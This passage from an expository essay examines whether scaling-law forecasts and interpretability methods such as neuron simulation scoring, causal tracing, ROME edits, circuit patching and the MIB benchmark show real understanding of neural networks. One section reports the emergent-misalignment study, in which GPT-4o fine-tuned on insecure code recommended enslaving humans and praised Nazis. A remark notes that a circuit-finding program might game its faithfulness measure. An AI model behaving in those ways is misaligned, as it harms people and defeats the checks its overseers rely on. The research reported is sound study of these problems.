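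By its own account, OpenAI gave the method a harder test with GPT-4. Shortly after the training run began, and without using any of its partial results, the company forecast the final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. The forecast was accurate, but OpenAI reported it only after the result was known. Marin, a project that trains language models in public, has since registered its forecasts in advance. FriendliAI's *About Delphi* reports that the forecast for the largest model in Marin's Delphi series, which has 25 billion parameters, came within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less computing than the run itself. Marin then registered a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active at a time. The actual loss was lower, as Liang (2026) announced in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*,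 but this still counts as an error in the forecast.

### Forecasting what a model can do

People care more about whether a model will solve maths problems or write malware than about its loss, but forecasts of these abilities have a much weaker record than forecasts of loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, performance got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, was too noisy to use or showed no trend.

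The trends were also fragile. Researchers compare models trained on different data by measuring their loss on some common text. When Lourie and colleagues switched that text from web pages to computer code, the training data that had looked better for a question-answering task looked worse. Scores on a test of common sense rose and fell erratically in one group's experiments but followed a clean curve in another's, although both groups had trained on some of the same data. Their experiments differed in details such as the number of answer choices per question. Lourie and colleagues think better technique may fix some of this fragility, as it once fixed problems that kept networks from training at all.

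Holding more things constant may be part of the fix. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss tracks capability well across changes of size and architecture as long as the training data stay the same. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski et al., 2026) reports controlled experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, in which task accuracy was forecast for runs with up to 6.7 times the training budget. This is a much smaller range than the 300-fold forecasts of loss. Accuracy is even harder to predict across models from different developers, because further training after the main run can bring out very different abilities in models that used similar amounts of computing. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore estimates the best accuracy achievable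 with a given amount of computing. That ceiling has stayed mostly stable over time, except in mathematical reasoning, where it keeps rising.

Hard tests pose a special problem, because small models score close to zero on them and a row of zeros has no trend. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get round this by giving the models hints, such as the opening part of a worked solution. They then fit one formula to both the size of the training run and the size of the hint. Above a minimum score, and in its simplest form, it is

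accuracy = σ(β1·C + β2·H + β3), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

Here C is the logarithm of the computing used in training, so it rises by 1 for every tenfold increase, H is the size of the hint, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose, for illustration, that β1 = 2, β2 = 10 and β3 = −47. Without a hint, a model with C = 19 scores 0.01% and one with C = 20 scores 0.1%, which are both too low for a practical test to distinguish. With a hint of 0.6, they score about 5% and 27%. Researchers can estimate β1 from the gap between these two scores and β2 from the effect of changing the hint. They can then set H to zero and predict that a model with C = 23 will score 27% without a hint.

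The largest model in the Delphi series scored 25.9% on a set of school maths problems. A law fitted to models that used at most a thousandth of its compute predicted this score to within 3 percentage points, while a standard scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Across five families of models and three tests, the standard method had a median error of 21 points, compared with 4.3 for the other method. In one family, the standard method predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%.

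The large models already existed when van Adrichem and colleagues chose their formula, so these were not forecasts in advance. The results also depended on training several copies of each small model from different random starts. With one copy of each, the average error on Delphi rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Researchers also already had other ways to make forecasts when the small models all score zero. Delphi's own team had forecast the largest model's accuracy by working out from other models how loss translates into accuracy. Other researchers had tracked the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, or let it attempt each problem many times. When van Adrichem and colleagues compared hints with repeated attempts, hints gave better forecasts.

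### Is a fitted curve understanding?

Forecasts can become more accurate even as the explanation behind them is lost. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces a fitted formula with a neural network, trained on the records of many earlier models, that forecasts how accuracy will develop. The network's average error on 66 tasks is 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for the formula, and it also works on kinds of models absent from its training data. Anyone who measures understanding by forecasting error alone would have to count this as growth in understanding, even though a second unexplained network has replaced the formula.

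By Woodward's standard, a scaling law does somewhat better than that. It can be used to answer some "what if" questions, such as what would happen to the loss if the model had twice as many parameters, and developers have checked those answers by building the models. It cannot predict what would happen with different data, because its constants are specific to the data they were fitted on. It also doesn't explain why the curve has this shape.

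Some theorists have tried to derive the power-law shape of the loss. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes a simplified model in which the loss follows a power law because the data do. Real data vary a great deal in a few directions and progressively less in the others, and the strength of the variation in the k-th direction falls roughly as a power of k. A model of limited size captures the strongest directions and misses the rest. If the strengths fall as 1/k², for example, the total strength beyond the first N directions is close to 1/N, so a model that captures twice as many directions misses about half as much. The theory also implies that model size and the amount of data should grow in step, in line with Hoffmann's result.

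With this kind of account, researchers would understand the curve, because they would know what the slope depends on and what would change it. But the derivation is for a much simpler system than a language model. For the networks that companies build, the formula is still mostly a regularity, as Kepler's laws were before Newton. Kepler's laws were real progress and gave people some understanding of the planets, though not of why they move as they do.

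### Scoring an explanation by what it lets someone predict

Prediction can also test an explanation of a single part of a network. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the best-known method in 2023, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. It has three steps:

- An explainer, which was GPT-4, reads passages of text together with a neuron's activation on each token. It writes a short explanation, such as "years".
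- A simulator, also GPT-4, receives the explanation and new passages but not the neuron's activations. It predicts the activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
- The researchers run the real network on the new passages and compute the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that carries no information scores about 0.

Take a neuron that someone has explained as "years", and two short passages.

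| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "years" |
|---|---|---|
| In | 0 | 0 |
| 1914 | 8 | 10 |
| the | 0 | 0 |
| king | 2 | 0 |
| fled | 0 | 0 |
| He | 0 | 0 |
| bought | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 8 | 0 |
| red | 0 | 0 |
| apples | 0 | 0 |

On the first passage alone, both columns have a mean of 2. Subtracting the mean from every entry, multiplying the two columns entry by entry and adding the products gives 60. The squares of the adjusted entries add up to 48 and 80, so the correlation is 60/√(48 × 80), or 0.97. With the second passage included, the correlation falls to 0.65, because the neuron responds to numbers in general and the explanation mentions only years. Nobody would have noticed this mismatch if all the passages had come from history books.

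Bills and colleagues scored explanations for all 307,200 neurons of this kind in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. Just over 1,000 of the explanations scored at least 0.8, and most scored poorly. For the passages, they mixed a random sample with a sample of those that activate the neuron most strongly. Most neurons are inactive most of the time, so a random sample alone would give little evidence of what activates them, but the strongest activations alone would miss a neuron's weaker and stranger responses.

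A high score turned out to be weaker evidence for an explanation than it seems. Later in 2023, Jing Huang and colleagues tested these same explanations by writing new sentences that should or should not activate each neuron if its explanation was right. They also changed the activations to test whether each neuron affected the network's behaviour as its explanation suggested. Even the highest-confidence explanations had many errors on the new sentences and little or no success in the second test. In 2025, Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues showed that scores from several popular methods barely change when an explanation is altered drastically, for instance by making it much too broad. The same year, Thomas Heap and colleagues found that automated scores of this sort were similar for trained networks and networks with random weights.

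The scores remain useful for rejecting bad explanations. But they only measure whether an explanation helps predict when a neuron is active on one selection of text, and an explanation can do that by describing the text without describing what the network does with it. Biderman and colleagues propose a harder test, using passages that differ from those that suggested the explanation and on which the obvious shortcuts no longer work. They cite a 2021 study of BERT, an earlier language model, in which neurons appeared to stand for simple concepts partly because the texts researchers had inspected varied so little. The many more neuron explanations that researchers published in 2026 may also describe the text rather than the network.

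### What surprised the experts

Researchers who understand neural networks should not often be surprised by how they behave. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published an experiment that surprised many. They gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security holes and did not disclose them. The model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of open questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that recommended enslaving humans or praised Nazis. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

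Before releasing the paper, they asked other researchers to rate how surprising each item would be on a long list of possible experiments and outcomes. The list mixed the real results with plausible invented ones. This was sensible because people who have heard a result tend to remember having expected it. Overall, the respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans and the references to Hitler.

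So experts working on these systems did not know that training on insecure code could change a model's behaviour so widely. But the survey is a crude measure of understanding. It asked for degrees of surprise rather than probabilities, so nobody can use it to calculate how well the respondents' expectations matched reality. It also covered only one set of results, chosen because they were striking. To show that understanding had grown, someone would have to ask for probabilities on many experiments, including dull ones, and repeat the survey a few years later.

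Jiaxin Wen and colleagues came closer to that in 2025, in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They collected pairs of competing research ideas from published papers, such as two ways of getting past a model's safety training, and asked human experts and language models which had scored better. On ideas about language processing, 25 experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on earlier results and that could look up papers was right 64.4% of the time. Unmodified models did no better than chance on the full set of pairs.

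Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues (2024) asked neuroscience experts and language models to tell a study's real abstract from a version with a changed result. The experts were right in 63% of cases and the models in 81%. Perhaps the models had learned regularities from a literature too large for any one expert to read. But a model's accurate guesses don't explain what the results depend on. The case that understanding has grown would be stronger if experts could learn the regularities from the model and then forecast better without it.

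### Why not just run the network?

One objection to testing explanations by their predictions is that researchers can already predict perfectly what a network will do on a given input by running it. No explanation can be more accurate than that, so predictive accuracy seems a strange standard for explanations.

In simulation scoring, GPT-4 used an explanation of a neuron in a far smaller network to predict that neuron's activations. The method is especially open to the objection that prediction is unnecessary, because the predictions were imperfect and the real activations take almost no compute to obtain. The defence is that the predictions test the explanation, much as a teacher asks a pupil to work out 17 × 23 to test the pupil's arithmetic.

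People often can't get the answer they need by running the network. A network that doesn't exist yet can't be run, and a company choosing between two designs wants to know which one to pay for. Running a network can also be expensive. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at a British government test of hacking ability costs about $3,000 to $5,000 per model, and tests for rare failures need many attempts. In their experiments on other tests, giving models a hint and one attempt per problem ranked those of nearly equal ability about as well as giving them five ordinary attempts.

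More importantly, each run gives the answer for only one input. Testing the first section's addition network on its training sums doesn't show how it will do on other sums, and the same is true of real networks. Biderman and colleagues describe models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models did well on standard tests but failed on sentences that researchers had written so that a simple rule about word patterns would give the wrong answer. Anyone who had known that the models relied on that rule could have predicted both results. In a more encouraging study, researchers trained hundreds of small models and found that particular internal patterns correlated with how each model behaved on unfamiliar inputs.

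Running the network on a given input is a better way to learn what it does with that input than relying on any explanation. An explanation is useful when it covers inputs that nobody has thought to try, and researchers should test it on those inputs.

### The same argument about brains

Neuroscientists now face this problem with their own models. In November 2026 Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault published a debate in *The Journal of Neuroscience* about whether AI models that predict brain activity will also help explain the brain. Several teams have bet tens of millions of dollars on such models, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). They are foundation models, large networks trained on broad data and then used for many purposes. Meta's *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) describes one built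 using more than 1,000 hours of brain scans from 720 people. It predicts brain responses to new videos, sounds and texts, even in people whose scans were not used to train it.

Some critics doubt that a neural network can explain the brain if nobody understands the network. "You can't explain one black box with another black box," the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick says in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026). The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* warns of "prediction without compression", which would leave scientists unable to understand either the brain or the model. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* is more hopeful, but it questions whether anyone will ever distil a model with so many parameters into something as short as Newton's laws, which can explain why a person on a spinning chair speeds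 up when they pull in their arms and legs. Without such a summary, a model could be as useless as the map in a Jorge Luis Borges story that is as large and detailed as the empire it depicts.

There is also direct evidence that a model can predict well using the wrong internal mechanism. Researchers usually test whether a model's activations predict the responses of brain cells. A team led by Kohitij Kar at York University also tested the reverse, using 1,320 pictures of objects such as bears, chairs and zebras. According to InternetUA's *ШІ виявився не таким схожим на людський мозок, як вважали вчені* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the models predicted the brain cells fairly well, but the brain cells predicted many of the models' internal features much less well. The team found no such gap when it compared one brain with another. The gap can arise even in a simple case. If a model has two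 units and one behaves exactly like a certain brain cell, the model predicts that cell perfectly, but the cell gives no information about the other unit, which may have no counterpart in the brain.

Yet a predictive model can be a good place to look for explanations, because scientists can record and change any part of it, which they cannot do with a living brain. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) suggests treating such models much as biologists treat fruit flies, as stand-ins that they can alter and experiment on. *How ‘Neural’ is a Neural Foundation Model?* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) examines a leading model of this kind as a physiologist would, by recording how each unit responds over time to simple test images. Another study used what a model had learned to tell which part of a mouse's visual system a cell came from, and to distinguish up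 to 11 types of cell. The scientists made this finding about the brain by examining what the model had learned, and could not have made it from the model's accuracy alone.

Brunton and Mineault also debated whether a model of the brain needs a body. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that it does, because brains evolved together with the bodies they control. With enough data, a model without a body might still predict recordings. Leaving out the body is a more serious problem for explanation, since what a brain cell does may depend on the missing muscles and senses.

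The doubters are right that predictive accuracy cannot settle whether a model explains the brain. More data of the same kind will not help, because a correlation can hold in every recording and still break when someone gives a drug or silences a group of cells. The Transmitter's *Trading places* concludes that scientists have to measure a system's parts and change them to find out which predictive relations would survive. This is difficult and often unethical in a human brain, but anyone with an artificial network's weights can do it in an afternoon.

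## Interventions inside the network

A neuron that is active whenever a language model is about to write "Prize" may help produce the word, or its activity may precede the word without causing it, as a falling barometer precedes a storm. Researchers can test this by changing only that neuron. Without the change, the same input gives the same activations every time, so any difference in the output must come from the change.

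The philosopher Ian Hacking thought that intervening could also settle whether something exists. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), he described physicists hunting for quarks who changed the charge on a small niobium ball by spraying it with electrons or positrons. "If you can spray them then they are real," he wrote. The physicists were relying on what electrons do to study something else, rather than testing a theory of electrons. By the same standard, a feature or circuit becomes more credible when researchers can use it to produce effects other than the ones that led them to it. But the argument supports belief in electrons, not in everything a theory says about them, and researchers can likewise change a real part of a network while being wrong about what it does.

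### Scoring a patch

Activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, becomes more informative with a scale. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a version called causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It takes three runs on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

- Clean run: the model reads the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle", while the researchers save every activation.
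- Corrupted run: they add random noise to the numbers that encode "The Space Needle", so the model loses track of the subject and usually gets the answer wrong.
- Patched run: they repeat the corrupted run but overwrite one activation with its saved clean value, then let the model compute everything after it as usual.

The recovery score is the share of the lost performance that the patch restores:

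recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If a patch raises the probability to 0.462, it restores 0.461 of the 0.922 that was lost, so the score is 0.5. A patch that changes nothing scores 0, and one that fully restores the probability scores 1. The score is negative if the patch lowers the probability further, and above 1 if it raises the probability above its clean-run value.

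Scores for different activations can add up to more than 1. If a piece of information passes through ten layers in a row, restoring it at any one of them may give a score close to 1.

### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The paper was the most detailed attempt at the time to explain a whole behaviour of a language model. GPT-2 small was already three years old and tiny by 2022 standards. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which move information between word positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately.

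Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads whose main pathway has three steps. First, some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it turns attention away from "John". Finally, the name movers attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues checked the copying separately by calculating what the name movers would output if they attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five words their output promoted most over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

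To score the circuit, they used logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next words before it converts them into probabilities. Let F(M) be the average gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John" in the full model. Let F(C) be the same gap when only the circuit C is working and researchers have replaced the output of every other head. They proposed three tests:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small, so the circuit does the task about as well as the model.
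- Completeness: for every set K of parts of the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small. Removing the same parts should do the same damage to the circuit and to the model.
- Minimality: every part should make a difference, at least once certain other parts are missing.

Testing for completeness can reveal omissions that testing for faithfulness misses. If a model has two separate routes to the answer and either one is enough, a circuit containing only one route is perfectly faithful. But removing that route from both the circuit and the model reduces the circuit's score to zero and leaves the model's performance unchanged.

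The full model's gap was 3.56 and the circuit fell short by 0.46, so it recovered 87% of the model's performance. It passed the completeness test when Wang and colleagues removed heads at random or one group at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging removals, they found sets of heads for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the original gap. A cruder circuit with fewer heads scored better on faithfulness, falling short of the full model by only 0.1, but it was a worse explanation because even random removals showed that it was incomplete.

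If the model finds the answer by avoiding repeated names, as the circuit suggests, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Repeating "John" once more did not hurt performance. They admitted that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit, but the control with "John" makes the result decent evidence that the model avoids repeated names.

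### How the 87% moved

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-examined this circuit in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Wang and colleagues had replaced the outputs of whole heads with averages over similar sentences about three different people, treating each word position separately. These choices and the alternatives to them were all reasonable. Replacing individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Using activations from a single other sentence instead of an average tended to lower it, as did ignoring word positions. Averaging over more sentences raised it.

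The version closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, with individual connections and specific positions, had a median well above 100%, meaning the isolated circuit preferred "Mary" more strongly than the full model did. If they had seen this overshoot instead of a 13% shortfall, they might have included different connections.

Even the order of the arithmetic affects a circuit's score. If the full model's gaps on two sentences are 4 and 0.5 and the circuit's are 3 and 1, adding the gaps before dividing gives 4/4.5, or 89%. Computing a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives (75% + 200%)/2, or 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gives their circuit a much higher score. Scores on individual sentences varied enormously, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many of them.

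Miller and colleagues concluded that the ablation method partly defines the task. Setting activations to zero removes even the information that a name should come next, so a circuit can pass the test only if it includes the components that compute it. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to determine which name comes next. Neither method is the correct test in general. No two of the seven earlier studies they examined had used the same method, so a reader couldn't have measured the field's progress by comparing the faithfulness scores in its papers.

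### Where does a model keep a fact?

Meng and colleagues applied causal tracing to 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one layer's activation at the last word of the subject ("Needle", in the example) recovered up to 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. At that word, feed-forward blocks contributed at most 6.6 points and attention at most 1.6. They proposed that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers store facts about a subject and that attention later carries those facts to the end of the prompt.

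They then tried to change a fact by editing the weights of one such block. Their method, ROME, treats a matrix of weights W as a memory. The subject supplies a list of numbers k, the key, and multiplying W by k returns another list, the value, which carries what the model knows about the subject. To store a new value v under the key k, a simplified version of the edit is

W(new) = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

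Here kᵀ is k written as a row. Suppose the Space Needle has the key (1, 0) and the Louvre has the key (0, 1), and that (1, 0) means Seattle and (0, 1) means Paris. A memory that returns each key unchanged gets both locations right. Editing it to place the Space Needle in Paris changes the rows of W from (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both keys now return (0, 1), as intended. But a third subject with the key (0.6, 0.8) used to return (0.6, 0.8) and now returns (0, 1.4), so the edit has unintentionally changed another fact. ROME reduces such damage by adjusting the formula with statistics about the keys that occur in Wikipedia text.

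On a standard test, ROME installed the new answer 99.8% of the time, though ordinary retraining of a single layer managed 99.6%. Its results were more impressive on a harder test with false statements. ROME's edits carried over to reworded prompts and didn't affect similar subjects, while rival methods did well on one of these measures and badly on the other. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the middle feed-forward blocks are important for storing facts.

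Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Many seemed to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successor MEMIT make their edits, yet edits to those layers still worked. So for each fact, they compared the recovery score at a layer with the success of an edit at that layer. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise. For example, an edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.95 scores 0.93/0.98, or about 0.95.

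If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, tracing results and editing success should rise together. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, their correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Those percentages are less dramatic than they look, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all of these, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to what the choice of layer already explained. It helped most when the edit imitated causal tracing itself, by making the model give the right answer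 despite noise on the subject. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

### What a successful edit is evidence for

The edit shows that changing those weights can change the answer, but not that the fact was stored there before. Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up over many layers, and that a strong enough change at one layer can override what the others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

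ROME also falls short of Hacking's standard. The physicists knew what electrons would do to the niobium ball before they sprayed it. ROME finds its new value by searching for numbers that make the model output "Paris", so getting that output mostly shows that the search worked. Success on reworded prompts is better evidence, because the search did not optimize for those prompts directly.

To support a claim about location, researchers have to make the same edit elsewhere and show that it works less well. Many earlier studies had changed only the part that their analysis picked out. Hase and colleagues do not reject causal tracing, which measures where a model's activations carry a fact during a run rather than where to intervene. Tracing also pointed to the last word of the subject, and ROME works better there, on average, than at other words.

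*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve practical goals. ROME achieved a practical goal, but knowing which layer held the fact contributed almost nothing to it. Counting successful edits as units of understanding would have missed this. Sharkey and colleagues also suspect that whole layers are too coarse a unit for describing what networks do.

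### The predicted effect for the wrong reason

Researchers have since tried to intervene more precisely by patching a single direction in a layer's activations instead of the whole layer. A direction is a particular combination of neurons, and researchers hope that one direction corresponds to one concept. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can have exactly the expected effect by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

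In a simple example, a network with three hidden neurons receives a number x, sets the neurons to (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second neuron plus the third. The output is always x and comes entirely from the third neuron. The first neuron tracks the input but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero.

When the input is 1, the network's neurons are (1, 0, 1). When it is 5, they are (5, 0, 5). We then patch from the second run into the first, but only along the direction that combines the first two neurons equally. The difference between the runs is (4, 0, 4), and its part along that direction is (2, 2, 0). Adding this to the first run gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch changes the output from 1 to 5, as if it had replaced the input, without changing the third neuron, which normally carries the input to the output. It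 does this by using the difference in the first neuron, which doesn't affect the output, to activate the second, which is normally zero.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in real models, in the indirect-object task and in the recall of facts. They also linked this pattern to ROME, whose edits can work through such a dormant pathway. This would help explain why editing succeeds in layers where tracing shows little effect.

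Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed a method for finding such directions, argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that everyone would find intuitive and desirable. They attributed the cases that Makelov and colleagues had seen in practice to how those experiments trained and evaluated the directions. In the three-neuron network, the diagnosis is clear because the patch does nothing once the researcher removes the disconnected neuron from the direction. But a useful direction in a large model may well include some part that never reaches the output, so finding such a part isn't enough to show that the direction is illusory. The reply doesn't refute the main lesson, which is that getting the right output from a patch does not show that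 the model normally computes it that way. Makelov and colleagues asked for additional evidence alongside patching and did not reject the method.

Ablation can mislead in the opposite direction, by making an important part look useless. Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers from GPT-2 at once, expecting the model to fail. The gap between "Mary" and "John" shrank by only 5%, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, had started to copy the name instead. Of the eight backup heads with the largest effect, only four had behaved much like name movers before the removal, and one had mainly copied the wrong name.

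Anyone who started with this experiment would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups come from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. Méloux and colleagues describe the general problem as overdetermination, in which several pathways can each produce the same behaviour on their own. The remedy is to remove parts in combination, as the completeness test requires, but a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible combinations.

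A third problem arises when researchers look for a whole algorithm inside a network. They write down the steps they expect, learn a mapping from the network's activations to those steps, and swap activations between runs to see whether the output changes as it would if the network were running the algorithm. The more flexible the mapping, the easier it is to pass this test. In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can match any network to any algorithm. In their experiments, flexible enough mappings perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for the indirect-object task, which those models cannot do.

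The mapping had performed the computation itself, much as the probe in the first section computed "Nobel Peace" before the network had. So a perfect score means little unless researchers limit the mapping, and choosing a limit requires an assumption about how networks store information. If they allow only straight-line directions, they may miss information stored in another form.

### Have the methods improved?

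Until 2025, most researchers tested a new method on one or two tasks and chose their own score. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, a benchmark that fixes the models, prompts and replacement activations, and keeps some of the test data private. It covers indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions in four language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. One part compares methods for finding circuits, and the other compares methods for finding a specific variable, such as the carried "1" in addition.

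For circuits, Mueller and colleagues compute

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the difference between the logits of the right answer and a chosen wrong one, N is the full network, C is the circuit and ∅ is the network with every part replaced. This is the recovery score again, for a circuit instead of a single activation. A method has to supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the network upwards, so it can't win by picking one convenient size. One measure rewards circuits for doing the task as well as possible, even better than the network. The other measures how far f is from 1 on average, and so penalises a circuit for doing too well as much as for doing too badly.

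The next table uses this second measure, for which 0 is best. The figures come from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, which reports a public competition that Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) ran on the benchmark. Edge attribution patching uses a couple of runs to estimate the effect of patching each connection, while exact patching needs a separate run for every connection.

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 |
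|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Edge attribution patching (2023) | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Refined version, varying inputs (2024) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Refined version, varying activations (2024) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Several methods combined (2025) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | not entered |
| Unstable connections filtered out (2025) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 |

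All these methods are far better than chance, and the 2024 refinements clearly helped in one column. After that the gains are tiny, and the oldest method in the table is still the best on Llama's multiple-choice questions. The combined methods improved more on the measure that rewards performance, though. Only three teams entered this part of the competition, and Arad and colleagues found no clear winner because the ranking depended on the measure.

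Exact patching was not reliably better than the quick estimates. On the indirect-object task in Qwen-2.5, it scored only 0.49. Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples because it is slow, but they also point out that the effect of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. The AND and OR neurons in the first section illustrate the same problem.

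The tests for variables copy a stored value from a model's work on one problem into its work on another. For example, 17 + 25 needs a carried 1, and 30 + 47 does not. If researchers have found where a model stores the carry, copying the value from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. No method did this well, possibly because these models don't carry at all. In Gemma-2 the results were no better than chance. In Llama-3.1 the best method succeeded 54% of the time on average across layers, which Mueller and colleagues call only a faint sign of success.

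Other variables were easier to find. For the continent, country and language of a city, the best method learned its directions from examples of the target variable. Features from sparse autoencoders, which are trained without such examples, did no better than plain neurons. In the 2025 competition, one team raised the average success rate for the country of a city in Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70% with more flexible mappings, but its results for the carried 1 did not improve. Given what Sutter and colleagues had proved, Arad and colleagues asked for more controls before concluding that the new mappings find variables the model actually uses.

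The summary of *MIB* for general readers says that newer methods generally outperform older ones, and presents this as evidence of real progress. That seems right for the period up to 2024, if progress means finding parts that reproduce a behaviour. The later evidence is thinner, and the failure on a procedure as simple as carrying a digit suggests that the field is much better at finding the parts than at working out what they compute.

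Work in 2026 has questioned how reliable these scores are. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that most methods for finding circuits still offer no guarantees, so small changes to the input can make a faithful circuit unfaithful. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, was built partly because switching the ablation method can reverse the ranking of the methods being compared. *MechRL* (2026) trains a program to find circuits. The program might get a high faithfulness score by exploiting flaws in the measure, so the paper also checks that a circuit contains the parts people had already identified, that removing it destroys the behaviour, and that a random circuit of the same size fails.

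Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the faithfulness score directly in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits to see whether the one with the better score also gave the model's own answers more often on new prompts. For circuits found by four automatic methods on four language tasks, the worse circuit scored better in 13% to 24% of pairs. Choosing at random would be wrong about half the time, so the score is informative. Its mistakes were also mostly small, lowering agreement with the model by one to two percentage points on average. However, when zeros were used as the replacement, the score did no better than chance on circuits for comparing years that Geng and colleagues had made by altering a known one, and its mistakes there lowered agreement by about 25 points.

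Geng and colleagues attribute the wrong rankings to the replacement signals. A circuit normally receives signals from the rest of the network, and an ablation swaps them for foreign ones, so the higher-scoring circuit may be the one least disrupted by unfamiliar inputs. To test this, they took 100 pairs of circuits that the score had ranked wrongly and restored some of the original signals. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs. The search had up to 50 attempts per pair, which makes success easier, but each correction also had to hold on new prompts. The test is still weakened by their use of foreign signals to judge which circuit was really better.

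MIB takes its replacement activations from other prompts, and these mistakes were rarest and had the least effect with replacements of that kind. Its finding that the leading methods beat random circuits is therefore reliable, but a difference of 0.01 between two of those methods is too small to trust.

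## Compression: shorter explanations that still work

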